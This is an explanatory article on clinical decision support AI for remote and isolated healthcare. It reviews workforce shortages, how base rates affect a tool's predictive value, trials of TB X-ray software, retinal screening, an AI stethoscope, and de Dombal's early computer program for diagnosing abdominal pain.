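# Clinical decision support AI for remote and isolated healthcare settings

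## What does a clinician lose when no specialist can be called?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. It ranges from a digital checklist on a phone to a language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, that comments on a treatment plan. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, for instance to warn prescribers that two drugs interact. Clinicians in remote and isolated places have a different reason to want it. They are usually generalists, meaning they have no specialist training in the problem at hand, and may be doctors, nurses, community health workers, medics, or clinical officers (who diagnose and prescribe without a medical degree). In a city, a generalist has specialist backup, meaning a specialist who can give an opinion, in person or remotely, in time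 to affect the decision. Generalists far from a city may get that opinion late or not at all.

Researchers have mostly studied clinical decision support AI where backup is plentiful. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 91% of clinical evaluations of AI took place in secondary or tertiary care, roughly hospitals and specialist services, and all of them in high-income countries. Results from those settings are a weak guide to how a tool will perform at a remote post, because the posts differ so much in who works there and what they can do for a patient.

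### A small hospital hours from help

In 2022, Australia's major cities had 160 specialists per 100,000 people, while remote and very remote areas had 53, according to *Health workforce* by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), the national health statistics agency. These figures count clinical hours as full-time posts. By the same measure, the cities had 427 doctors of all kinds per 100,000 people and very remote areas had 205. Very remote areas had more nurses and midwives per person, with 1,232 per 100,000 against 1,159 in the cities. So the person who has to decide about a patient's chest pain at a very remote clinic may well be a nurse, and software designed for someone with a doctor's training could suit her badly.

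Specialists who live outside the cities cluster in the bigger towns. Rural Health West's *Profile of the rural resident specialist workforce 2025* (2026) lists 230 resident specialists, across 25 specialties, in the rural parts of Western Australia, a state that covers about a third of the continent. A year earlier the total was 205, and almost 80% of them worked in larger regional centres, according to Rural Health West's *Medical specialist shortfalls persist in rural WA despite workforce growth* (2025). That left a little over 40 for the rest of rural Western Australia.

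Counts of general practitioners (GPs) are harder to interpret. *GP distribution*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), reports 68 full-time GPs per 100,000 people in remote communities in 2024, against 113 nationally. AIHW's *Rural and remote health* (2023) instead reports that the GP rate rises with remoteness, but warns that the data may combine general practice with on-call and hospital work. Remote GPs often also work as emergency and ward doctors, so they may want help with a wider range of problems than city GPs do.

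Potentially avoidable deaths also rise with remoteness. These are deaths before age 75 from conditions that good primary or hospital care might have prevented. In 2022–2024, the rate was 252 per 100,000 in very remote areas and 88 in major cities, according to AIHW's *Remoteness area*. A lack of specialists doesn't explain the whole gap, since people in remote areas also smoke more and earn less. But coronary heart disease and diabetes together make up 42% of the gap among men and 45% among women, and a generalist can find and treat both early, given the right tests and timely advice.

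Live video can give this clinician a specialist's second opinion. For *Exploring plausible futures for artificial intelligence in rural healthcare*, Cain, Curtis and colleagues (2026) ran a workshop with forty people at a South Australian rural health conference. Participants named live video review by specialists, for strokes and cardiac arrests, among the real advances of the past two decades. But video doesn't supply a CT scanner or a quick transfer, and it may not restore feedback. A nurse who puts a patient on an evacuation flight may never hear whether the chest pain was a heart attack, and without hearing about outcomes she can't tell whether she sends too many patients or too few.

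### A clinic without a doctor

In much of sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, the generalist is a clinical officer, a nurse or a community health worker, and these workers are in short supply too. The World Health Organization's African Region had 5.72 million health workers in 2024, about 46% of what it needs, according to WHO Africa's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify*. Ghana News Agency's *Africa’s Health Workforce growing, but shortages, migration and unemployment threaten gains* (2026) gives a density of 23.7 workers per 10,000 people, which corresponds to a much smaller total of 2.67 million. Neither account explains the difference, but the smaller count may leave out some occupations. In the same release, WHO Africa estimates that 943,000 trained health workers in the region had no job in 2024, so part of the shortage is due to a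 lack of money for salaries, which software does not address.

Travel time to care depends heavily on whether the patient has a vehicle. *Urban–Rural Disparities in Geographic Healthcare Accessibility* modelled travel times for 2020 and found that 88% of Nigerians were within 15 minutes of a health facility by motor transport, but only 56% on foot. Access looks worse in surveys of patients. *Analysis of travel-time to HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa reveals inequities* reports that over half of the people with HIV in Malawi and Zambia said they could not reach a facility within an hour. It also notes that most people in the region walk to care, and that reported and modelled times rest on different assumptions.

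Hospitals are even farther away. In 2018, 28% of women of childbearing age in sub-Saharan Africa lived more than two hours from the nearest one. *Modeling Geographical Accessibility and Inequalities to Childbirth Services* cites this figure, along with research linking delays of even 10 to 30 minutes to stillbirths and maternal deaths. A clinical officer who suspects obstructed labour has to act long before anyone can confirm the diagnosis.

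Susanto and colleagues report that clinicians in these conditions have few confirmatory tests, so they rely on their own experience or ask a peer. The peer usually has the same training and lacks the same tests. High patient numbers leave little time for either, so a tool that adds minutes to each visit may go unused even if its advice is good.

Many clinics with no specialist to call are in crowded suburbs within reach of a teaching hospital, and much of the best trial evidence on decision tools comes from clinics like these. Their results should apply fairly well to remote clinics as far as staff training is concerned, but less well when the benefit depends on the patient being able to reach a hospital.

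### A crew that cannot leave

An Antarctic station in winter, a ship in mid-ocean or a spacecraft typically has one doctor or medic and a fixed stock of drugs and instruments. The medic can often still speak to a specialist, but on a voyage to Mars a radio signal could take about 20 minutes each way, which rules out conversation in an emergency. Evacuation may be impossible for days or months.

A clinician who can't call a specialist needs a different kind of advice. A rural nurse or clinical officer can usually still transfer the patient, even if the journey is slow and expensive, and many tools are designed to help with that decision. Susanto and colleagues give the example of software that tells a stroke caused by a blocked vessel from one caused by bleeding, so that dispatchers can decide who needs the air ambulance. It would be of very little use in a region without helicopters. The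 medic on an ice-bound station needs advice about how to treat the patient with the drugs on hand and what to watch for overnight. Feedback is also scarcest in such places, because a small crew has so few serious cases to learn from.

### Four kinds of tool

Fixed protocols are the simplest form of decision support. The software leads the user through set questions and applies written rules. Under the WHO's guidelines for childhood illness, for example, a one-year-old with a cough who takes 40 or more breaths a minute has fast breathing, and the health worker treats for pneumonia. Anyone can inspect the rules, and the software runs on a cheap phone with no signal, but it can't help with problems the rules' writers didn't foresee.

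Risk scores combine several measurements into a probability. For example, they can use a patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking to estimate the chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Susanto and colleagues describe a prototype decision support tool for primary care doctors in Indonesia, where specialists and advanced equipment are hard to reach. Doctors who tried it assessed risk better, prescribed statins more appropriately and decided faster, but its effect on real patients still needs testing.

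Image and signal readers are AI tools that analyse a retinal photograph, a chest X-ray or an electrical tracing of the heart and return a grade or a warning. Developers train them on large collections of expert-labelled examples. They come closest to replacing an absent specialist on a narrow task, provided the clinic has the camera or electrodes and someone can get a usable image or tracing.

Language models accept free text on almost any subject and answer in prose. Researchers have tried using them in Kenyan primary care clinics to give a second opinion, in the form of written feedback on a care plan the clinician has already drafted. *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), by the global health non-profit PATH, describes another use, a chatbot in Hindi and Telugu for community health workers who look after pregnant women in rural India. It also cites tests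 in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 12 to 20 percentage points lower on medical reasoning in African and South Asian languages than in English. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. Mixed speech is still a problem for software trained on standard text. PATH gives the example of a health worker who says "blood pressure low hai", which mixes English and Hindi.

Of these kinds, the broader ones are harder to check. A nurse can check a breathing-rate rule with a watch, but she has almost no way to check a fluent paragraph about an unfamiliar disease. Huang, Williams and Helle (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence in rural health care*, a policy paper for the US National Rural Health Association, that the simpler methods also need less computing power. This is an advantage where broadband is poor and the hardware is old.

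### What a flag means

Many tools flag patients who may have a disease. How much a clinician should trust a flag depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and on how common the disease is among the patients being tested.

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of well people whom it leaves unflagged. Developers usually advertise these two numbers, but both are calculated from people already known to be ill or well, and the clinician doesn't yet know whether her patient is ill. When the tool flags a patient, she wants to know the predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged patient has the condition. To calculate it, she needs sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the patients on whom she uses the tool.

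Suppose a clinic uses a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients. At a base rate of 2%, 20 of them have the disease and 980 do not. The tool flags 16 of the 20 (80%) and 98 of the 980 (10%), so 14% of the 114 flagged patients have the disease. At a base rate of 10%, the same tool flags 80 patients with the disease and 90 without it, so 47% of the flagged patients have the disease.

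| Base rate | Ill people flagged | Well people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is ill | Ill people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% | 60 |

As a formula:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Using odds makes this calculation quicker at the bedside. This tool flags 80% of ill people and 10% of well people, so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by eight. A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, which a flag raises to 8 to 49, or a probability of 14%. The multiplier is the same everywhere, but the resulting probability depends on the base rate.

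### From the referral hospital to the village

The patients a tool's developers see at a referral hospital have already felt ill enough to seek care, and a nurse or doctor has examined them and decided to refer them. Each step screens out healthy people. If 30% of those who arrive have the disease, a flag from the tool in the example is right 77% of the time, and the hospital's doctors will reasonably think well of it. In a village clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, 86% of the same tool's flags are false alarms.

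The tool may also be less accurate in practice. Hospital patients tend to have advanced disease, which is easier to detect than the early disease seen in a village clinic. Villagers without the disease may have other conditions that were rare in the training data, such as scars from old tuberculosis on a chest X-ray. If specificity fell from 90% to 80%, the false alarms at a 2% base rate would double to 196, and only one flag in 13 would be right. Huang and colleagues add that rural patients, who are often older and have several illnesses at once, are under-represented in the data developers use to build these tools, and that small rural hospitals have little capacity to evaluate a product before they buy it.

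Tools that report a probability instead of a flag have the same problem. Calibration is the agreement between a tool's stated probabilities and how often the condition is present. Suppose developers tuned the example tool where the base rate was 10%, so that it reports "47%" for each patient it would flag. In the village, only 14% of those patients have the disease, so the stated probability is more than three times the actual rate, even though sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

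The error can also go in the opposite direction, because remote patients aren't always at low risk. *Rural health snapshot reveals ‘shameful failure’* (Burge, 2025) reports that the burden of coronary heart disease in remote and very remote Australia is 2.2 times that of the cities, and the burden of chronic kidney disease is 3.1 times. Burden combines how common a disease is with how much harm it does, so these figures are not base rates. Still, a risk score tuned on city patients could easily give probabilities that are too low in these areas. By contrast, doctors screen polar crews before departure, so many serious diseases should be rarer among them than in any clinic.

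False alarms also do more harm far from a hospital. In a city, the 98 healthy people who were flagged might each have a blood test the same afternoon. From the village, each might face a day's travel and lost wages, and that burden affects how likely a disease has to be before a further test does more good than harm.

The four ill people whom the tool missed at the 2% base rate are easier to overlook, because they are among 886 unflagged patients who are nearly all well. A clinician who has seen the tool be right about hundreds of healthy people has good reason to become less watchful. This can lead to automation bias, in which a clinician acts on a tool's wrong advice, or misses what it fails to mention, because she trusts it. In a hospital, a colleague or a later laboratory result has a fair chance of exposing the mistake. At an isolated post, the next check may not come until the patient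 returns, sicker. If the patient never returns, the clinician goes on trusting the tool as much as before.

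## How well do tools that read images and heart signals work in remote clinics?

Tools that read images and heart signals are used for narrow questions, such as whether a patient with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. In accuracy studies, they often match specialists. There is much less evidence that they get patients treated sooner or keep them healthier, and a large randomised trial of an AI stethoscope found no increase in diagnoses of heart failure.

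Researchers mostly report accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Rural Healthcare Delivery* (Balakrishnan, Velusamy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 109 studies published between 2019 and 2024. Of the 49 studies on chronic diseases, 42 gave figures such as accuracy. But even a tool that reads every image correctly won't help if the patients it flags never reach a hospital.

### From a picture to a referral

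Someone who isn't a specialist first records the image or heart signal. A nurse photographs the back of the eye, a technician takes a chest X-ray, or a GP holds a sensor against the chest. This takes some skill, because a blurred photograph or poor positioning can hide disease.

Software then checks whether the recording is good enough to read. If it isn't, the nurse tries again, and after a few failures the result is "unreadable".

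If the recording passes, a trained model turns it into a score. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) usually gives a number from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. It also marks the suspicious area of the lung, as Malaysia's Ministry of Health explains in *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray*. A higher score means TB is more likely, but the score isn't a probability. In a Ugandan study, only 2.5% of people who scored between 0.4 and 0.59 and gave a valid sample had TB.

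Finally, the software compares the score with a cut-off and returns "refer" if the score is above it or "do not refer" if it is below. A person has to choose the cut-off. A lower one misses fewer ill people but sends more healthy people for further tests.

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds for chest x-ray-based tuberculosis* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports data on this trade-off from 52,835 people aged 15 and over in Uganda. The team screened people with and without symptoms in tents near health facilities, markets and transport hubs around Kampala. A program called qXR read each X-ray on the spot. For most of the study, the team asked anyone who scored 0.1 or more for sputum (coughed-up mucus). A local health facility tested the sputum with Xpert, which detects the genetic material of the TB bacterium.

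At the manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 0.5, the program had an estimated sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 89.9% and reduced specificity to 83.6%. The table applies these figures to 10,000 people, 1% of whom have TB, roughly the rate the study's results imply.

| Cut-off | People with TB flagged | People with TB missed | Healthy people flagged | Chance that a flagged person has TB |
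|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79 | 21 | 515 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 1,624 | 5% |

The lower cut-off finds 11 more people with TB but also flags about 1,100 more healthy people, or roughly 100 for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how far those 100 people have to travel for a sputum test. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review not yet peer-reviewed, that the health programme should choose the cut-off because the choice depends on how common TB is locally and how many confirmatory tests the programme can run.

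The sensitivity figures are less certain than they appear in the table. The team didn't ask for sputum from the 83% of people screened who scored below 0.1, and assumed that one in 1,000 of them had TB. If the true number was three in 1,000, sensitivity at the lower cut-off would be about 75% instead of 90%. Screening studies often have this problem because testing thousands of apparently healthy people is expensive.

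A programme can also set different cut-offs for different patients. TB was four times as common among the men in Uganda as among the women, so a man was more likely to have TB than a woman with the same score. Sung and colleagues calculated that about one sputum test in 50 would be positive at a score of 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women of 40 and over. Using separate cut-offs by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. The gain is small, but it takes almost no extra work once the software has the patient's age and sex.

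### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early detection and treatment can often prevent blindness, so health services try to photograph the eyes of everyone with diabetes regularly.

Thailand has good reasons to want software that reads eye photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, or one for every 22,500. Half of them practise in Bangkok, while most people with diabetes live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work. Before the software was introduced, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away to be read, which could take up to ten weeks, according to the technology news site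 Fudzilla.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when clinics got results immediately. The team, which included Google researchers, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, visiting regularly over eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Pathum Thani borders Bangkok, so some of these clinics were hardly remote.

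The software could help the nurses, whose ability to assess the photographs varied, Beede and colleagues found, although most felt comfortable judging whether disease was present. But the clinics could not always produce photographs that met the software's minimum standard for image quality. Cameras of this kind work best in a dark room, where the pupil widens by itself, and a busy clinic may not have one available. If the software runs on a distant server, the nurse also has to upload each photograph, so a slow connection delays everyone waiting.

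Strict quality checks are useful because a model may miss disease in a murky photograph. But when a photograph fails the check, the nurse has to either ask the patient to come back or refer someone whose eyes may be healthy to a hospital 100 km away.

Suppose a clinic photographs 100 patients, ten of whom need a specialist, and the software can't read 20 of the photographs. If unreadable photographs are equally common among patients who do and don't need a specialist, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the rest, it would correctly flag about seven patients and wrongly flag about four. If the clinic also refers everyone with an unreadable photograph, about 31 people travel, 20 of them only because their photographs couldn't be read. If the clinic sends those 20 home instead, it misses two patients who need a specialist, in addition to the one the software missed. It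 then finds about seven of the ten, although the software's advertised sensitivity is 90%.

Beede and colleagues set out to study how the software fitted into the nurses' work, not to measure its accuracy or its effect on patients' sight. The later Thailand Prospective Study measured the accuracy of the same company's software in routine screening, where it gave results while the patient was still in the room. The software and the human specialists each correctly cleared about 95% of the patients who didn't need referral, as judged by three US retina specialists.

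The study had a single arm, with no randomly chosen comparison group, so it can't show that more patients kept their sight. *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, which analyses data from 3,507 of its participants at five hospitals, reports that the study excluded anyone whose eyes could not be photographed. It therefore left out some of the patients for whom the software is least useful. The five hospitals ranged from Rajavithi, a large hospital in Bangkok, to district hospitals in Chiang Mai province, and even the smaller ones probably had better rooms and internet connections than a village clinic.

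It is also unclear how many flagged patients go on to see an ophthalmologist. A patient who hears the result from a nurse in person may be more likely to make the trip than one who gets a letter ten weeks later. If so, the speed of the software could matter more than a few points of accuracy. Testing this would require counting how many patients attend.

### Tuberculosis on a chest X-ray

TB screening has the strongest evidence of the four uses, and a few of the studies took place in villages. Since 2021, WHO has recommended that screening programmes may use software in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over, in populations where it recommends TB screening. WHO calls the recommendation conditional and rates the evidence for it as low certainty. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives accuracy only as ranges because the evaluations differed too much to combine. WHO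 kept the recommendation in a 2025 guideline.

WHO also checks individual products, and in June 2025 it announced that six had met its standards after an independent assessment, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a WHO announcement reposted by EATG, a European HIV patients' group. WHO does not yet recommend the software for children under 15, and it says that people who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before they start treatment. A remote clinic therefore needs an Xpert machine, or a way to get sputum to one, for the software to be of much use.

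The software may raise fewer false alarms in a village than in a clinic. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a review, cites a study of adults with symptoms in Karachi, where an earlier version of qXR had 93% sensitivity and 75% specificity. In the Uganda study, which recruited passers-by, specificity was 84% at about 90% sensitivity. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions and different confirmatory tests. But the difference is plausible, since most passers-by have clear lungs and people who come to a clinic with a cough often have another lung disease that looks like TB.

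Old scars and other lung conditions still cause false alarms. Among the Ugandans aged 40 and over, 26% scored 0.1 or more, compared with 9% of the younger ones, although TB was about equally common in both groups. Screening will therefore produce more false alarms in an older village than in a younger one.

X-ray screening also finds people with TB whom a nurse would not suspect. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* describes a mobile service in rural South Africa that screened 9,914 people and found 99 with TB. Nearly 79% of the 99 had no symptoms and gave sputum only because of the software's score. A radiologist who read the same X-rays without knowing the results judged 19 of the 99 to be normal. The team had chosen a low cut-off to find as many cases as possible, which made the software less specific than the radiologist. The next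 version of the program matched the radiologist on both sensitivity and specificity.

The most useful recent trial for remote places screened adults in 182 villages in a mostly rural district of Lesotho, using a portable X-ray machine, and in a semi-rural part of South Africa. *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology alone and in combination with ...* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20,023 adults. The trial tested whether a finger-prick blood test for inflammation could save money by reducing the number of Xpert tests. In one approach, everyone with an X-ray score above a cut-off went straight to Xpert. In the other, people with middling scores had the blood test first and went on to Xpert only if the result was raised.

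Of 73 people whom at least one approach identified as having TB, the software alone found 69, while the software plus the blood test found 60. Each case cost $5,454 to find with the software alone and $7,486 with the blood test added. The researchers also calculated that giving everyone an Xpert test would find more people with TB than the software alone, but at a higher average cost per case.

Even the cheaper approach screened about 290 people for each case it found. Reither and colleagues note that WHO recommends such screening in the general population where at least 0.5% of people have TB. The 73 cases were less than 0.4% of participants, though the true rate was probably higher because any screening misses some cases. Still, a district with little TB would pay more per case found for the same equipment and staff.

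The team had to choose new cut-offs at the start of the trial because the scores depended heavily on the X-ray machine used. A clinic that uses a cut-off from a hospital with different equipment may end up with a very different number of referrals.

After a positive Xpert result, the team referred the patient to the nearest health facility. About eight weeks later, staff visited or phoned these patients and checked TB registers to see who had started treatment. The trial's main results are the number of cases found and the money spent. Every participant went through both approaches, so the trial had no unscreened group for comparing health outcomes.

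The best evidence from a randomised comparison with usual care is older and comes from a city. *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at a crowded clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, staffed by nurses and clinical officers with no physicians. The team randomly assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to usual care, to HIV testing, or to HIV testing plus a chest X-ray read by software. If the software gave a high score, the team tested the patient's sputum at the clinic, and patients with a positive result could start treatment there.

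Within 56 days, 15 people in the X-ray group had started TB treatment, compared with 8 in the group that had only HIV testing and 5 under usual care. The median wait for treatment was one day in the X-ray group and 11 days under usual care. These results are encouraging, but they come from very few patients, and the difference in how many people started treatment could have been due to chance. After 56 days, two people in the X-ray group and two under usual care still had undiagnosed TB.

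In Blantyre, the software also flagged many people who did not have TB. It scored 305 of 448 X-rays above the cut-off, and only 12 of the 279 people who then completed an Xpert test had TB. The researchers estimated a 0% chance that the whole package was cost-effective, even at a threshold of $1,200 per year of healthy life gained, though they counted costs and benefits over only 56 days. The software has improved since then, and the trial in Lesotho and South Africa used a version two generations newer.

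A remote clinic would find the one-day wait hard to reproduce, even with similarly trained staff. It depended on having an Xpert machine on site, drugs in stock and a TB officer to start treatment. A radiologist also read every X-ray remotely, and staff phoned patients with other abnormal findings to ask them to return. A clinic that sends sputum away by motorbike and whose patients have no phone could lose much of the time saved.

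### Ultrasound sweeps in pregnancy

Ultrasound can show how far along a pregnancy is, whether there are twins and whether the baby is lying head down. Finding the right views normally takes long training, and few remote clinics have a sonographer. Researchers have therefore developed blind sweeps, in which a nurse or midwife with brief training moves the probe across the woman's belly in a fixed pattern of lines, without looking for any particular view. Software then picks out usable frames and estimates the age of the pregnancy or the baby's position.

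The potential benefit is large where the nearest hospital is hours away. A midwife who learns at 36 weeks that the baby is lying bottom-first has time to arrange a hospital birth, but during labour it may be too late to travel. A good estimate of gestational age also helps her tell premature labour from normal labour, which is treated differently.

Some published results from rural settings are at a much earlier stage than this. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite work in rural Peru in which software outlined fetal structures on ultrasound images with 90.1% accuracy. Outlining is one part of such a tool. It doesn't establish that a midwife's own sweeps would give the right dates, or that a woman would reach a hospital in time because of them.

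The quality check matters even more here than for a photograph. A nurse can see that a picture of an eye is blurred, but a novice has little idea whether she has swept the probe in the right place. If the software gives an answer after a bad sweep, she can't tell that anything went wrong. A false "head down" result could be worse than no scan, because it might persuade a family to cancel a planned journey.

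In a convincing trial, novices and a sonographer would scan the same women, and researchers would then count how many of those with a dangerous finding gave birth in a hospital. Even perfectly accurate scans might change little at a clinic with no ambulance, in which case the money would be better spent on transport.

### Heart signals in general practice

Heart failure means the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. It often begins with breathlessness and tiredness, which have many other causes, so doctors often discover it only when the patient is admitted to hospital. An AI stethoscope might catch it earlier. In 15 seconds, it records the heart's sounds and a simple electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Three algorithms then give yes-or-no answers about a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes) and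 diseased heart valves.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested the device in 205 UK general practices with a combined total of more than 1.5 million registered patients. They randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, and the other 109 carried on as usual. The researchers counted new diagnoses of heart failure in the patients' health records over 12 months.

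The practices with the stethoscopes didn't diagnose more heart failure than the other practices. Their rate was 0.94 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so a large increase is very unlikely. The stethoscopes also didn't shift diagnosis from hospitals to the community, the other main hope.

Clinicians seem to have used the device rarely. The 972 who used it recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, or one a month. Even if every examination was of a different patient, fewer than 2% of the patients registered at those practices were examined with it. Some practices used it less over time, according to Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an article from Imperial College London, which led the trial. The device added steps to the appointment and didn't connect well with the practices' electronic records.

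Medcalf also reports that clinicians found nearly twice as many new cases of heart failure, and three times as many irregular rhythms, among patients examined with the stethoscope as among those who weren't. The researchers take this as a sign that the device works when people use it. They may be right, but this comparison is much weaker than the randomised one. GPs are more likely to use the device on patients who are breathless and have swollen ankles, and they would find more heart failure in such patients with an ordinary stethoscope too.

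Counting diagnoses goes further than measuring accuracy, because a patient is counted only after completing the follow-up tests. In the UK, a GP who suspects heart failure can usually order a blood test and then refer the patient for an ultrasound scan of the heart. The trial's headline results don't cover survival or quality of life. Particle.news' *AI Stethoscope Speeds Detection of Three Heart Conditions in GP Trial*, a news summary, mentions high false-positive rates for suspected heart failure. These errors would be a bigger burden where patients have to fly to get follow-up tests.

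Another British trial suggests that the problem isn't limited to stethoscopes. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested software that moved suspicious chest X-rays requested by general practices to the front of the reading queue. The software had no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway. Reading an X-ray sooner can't help much if most of the patient's wait comes after it has been read.

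It is hard to know how well the stethoscope would work in a remote clinic. A nurse with no cardiologist to call has more reason to use it than a London GP, and if she keeps paper records, its poor links with electronic records wouldn't affect her. But the device sends its recordings to the cloud for analysis, according to the same news summary, so it couldn't analyse them during an internet outage. A medic at an Antarctic station in winter would also have no easy way to confirm a finding of valve disease and no surgeon to repair the valve.

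## Can structured questions guide a medic or health worker who is alone?

Many of the problems a lone medic faces, such as a sailor's stomach pain or a toddler's fever, don't produce an image or a heart tracing. The medic has to decide what to ask, what to feel for and what the answers mean. Since the 1970s, developers have tried to help with tools that set the questions in advance. Inexperienced clinicians seem to make better decisions with these tools, but much of the improvement may come from asking the questions rather than from the computer's analysis of the answers.

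### A program for stomach pain

In the early 1970s, F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds in England wrote a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that began within the past week. The pain may have a serious cause such as appendicitis, which may need an operation within hours, or it may go away without anyone finding a cause. Doctors call the second kind non-specific abdominal pain, and about half of the patients in the team's first trial had it.

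The user fills in a form with a fixed list of findings, such as where the pain started, where it is now and whether the belly is tender. For each disease, the program stores how often patients with that disease had each finding. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports that by the 1980s these frequencies came from 6,000 patients in 13 countries. The program starts with how common each disease is and uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities after every finding. The same theorem gives a predictive value from a base rate, but here it is applied to several diseases at once.

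The table shows two such updates for a young man with stomach pain. The numbers are invented, and a real program would use more diseases and many more findings.

| | Non-specific pain | Appendicitis | Kidney stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| How often the pain moves to the lower right | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Probability after this finding | 33% | 64% | 3% |
| How often it hurts when the examiner lets go of the belly | 20% | 60% | 10% |
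| Probability after both findings | 15% | 85% | under 1% |

To get the third row, the program multiplies each starting probability by the frequency below it. This gives 6.5, 12.5 and 0.5, which add up to 19.5. The program then divides each product by 19.5 to get the new probabilities and ranks the diseases, with appendicitis first.

Absent findings also affect the probabilities. If the examiner had recorded no pain on letting go of the belly, appendicitis would have ended at 47% and non-specific pain at 49%. A single examination mistake can therefore change the advice, and the program can't detect the mistake.

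The multiplication also assumes that, among people with the same disease, having one finding doesn't change the chance of having another. That is often untrue. Someone whose belly hurts when he coughs will probably also say that it hurts when he moves, and a program that counts both as separate evidence will overstate the certainty of a diagnosis.

In 1971, the Leeds team compared the program with doctors on 304 patients admitted to a surgical unit. A registrar (a surgeon partway through specialist training) examined each patient, and the program worked from his findings. The doctors didn't see its answers. The program's top diagnosis was right for 91.8% of patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

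The program did much worse elsewhere. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reports that it was right 48% to 59% of the time when tested on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, compared with 56% to 62% for an amended version and 65% for the hospitals' own clinicians. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

### The form or the computer?

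Yet hospitals that introduced the program seemed to treat patients better. Adams and colleagues studied 16,737 patients at eight English hospitals, comparing results at most of the hospitals before and after the program arrived. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a very junior one, made the right diagnosis 45.6% of the time before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before the operation fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Surgeons also opened the abdomens of fewer patients who turned out not to need emergency surgery.

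A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes, such as doctors taking more care because they knew researchers were watching. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The definition of accuracy may also have exaggerated the system's benefit. The researchers counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients with no initial diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. Some of those new diagnoses may have been guesses that turned out to be right.

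The part of the study most useful to remote clinics compared groups of doctors who used different parts of the system, with 112 doctors at four of the hospitals. Accuracy was 45.7% at the start, 56.7% for doctors who used only the structured form, and 64.8% for those who used the form and the computer. Where doctors also received feedback on their own performance, every hospital averaged at least 68%. The form alone came with a gain of 11 percentage points, the computer with another eight, and the feedback with at least three more.

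A form could remind a tired junior doctor to ask about things he would otherwise forget. It could also make the answers more reliable, if everyone who fills it in means the same thing by words like "tender". In *Observer Variation in Clinical Diagnosis*, a study of 552 patients with abdominal pain, the researchers at first disagreed a good deal about patients' histories and examinations, but much less after they agreed on definitions.

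Even de Dombal's later work suggests that doctors needn't consult the computer about each patient. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care in patients* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared kinds of support for doctors in 12,506 patients at one urban and one rural hospital. Doctors who used the form with live advice from the computer did better than those who used the form alone. Those who used the form after practising on a computer teaching package did at least as well as those with live advice.

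Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of the field, went further and credited much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback. He wanted future work to concentrate on those and drop the computer. That seems too strong, given the eight extra points in the English trial. Still, the form looks like the best value of the three. It costs almost nothing and works without electricity, and a nurse at an isolated clinic can start using it right away.

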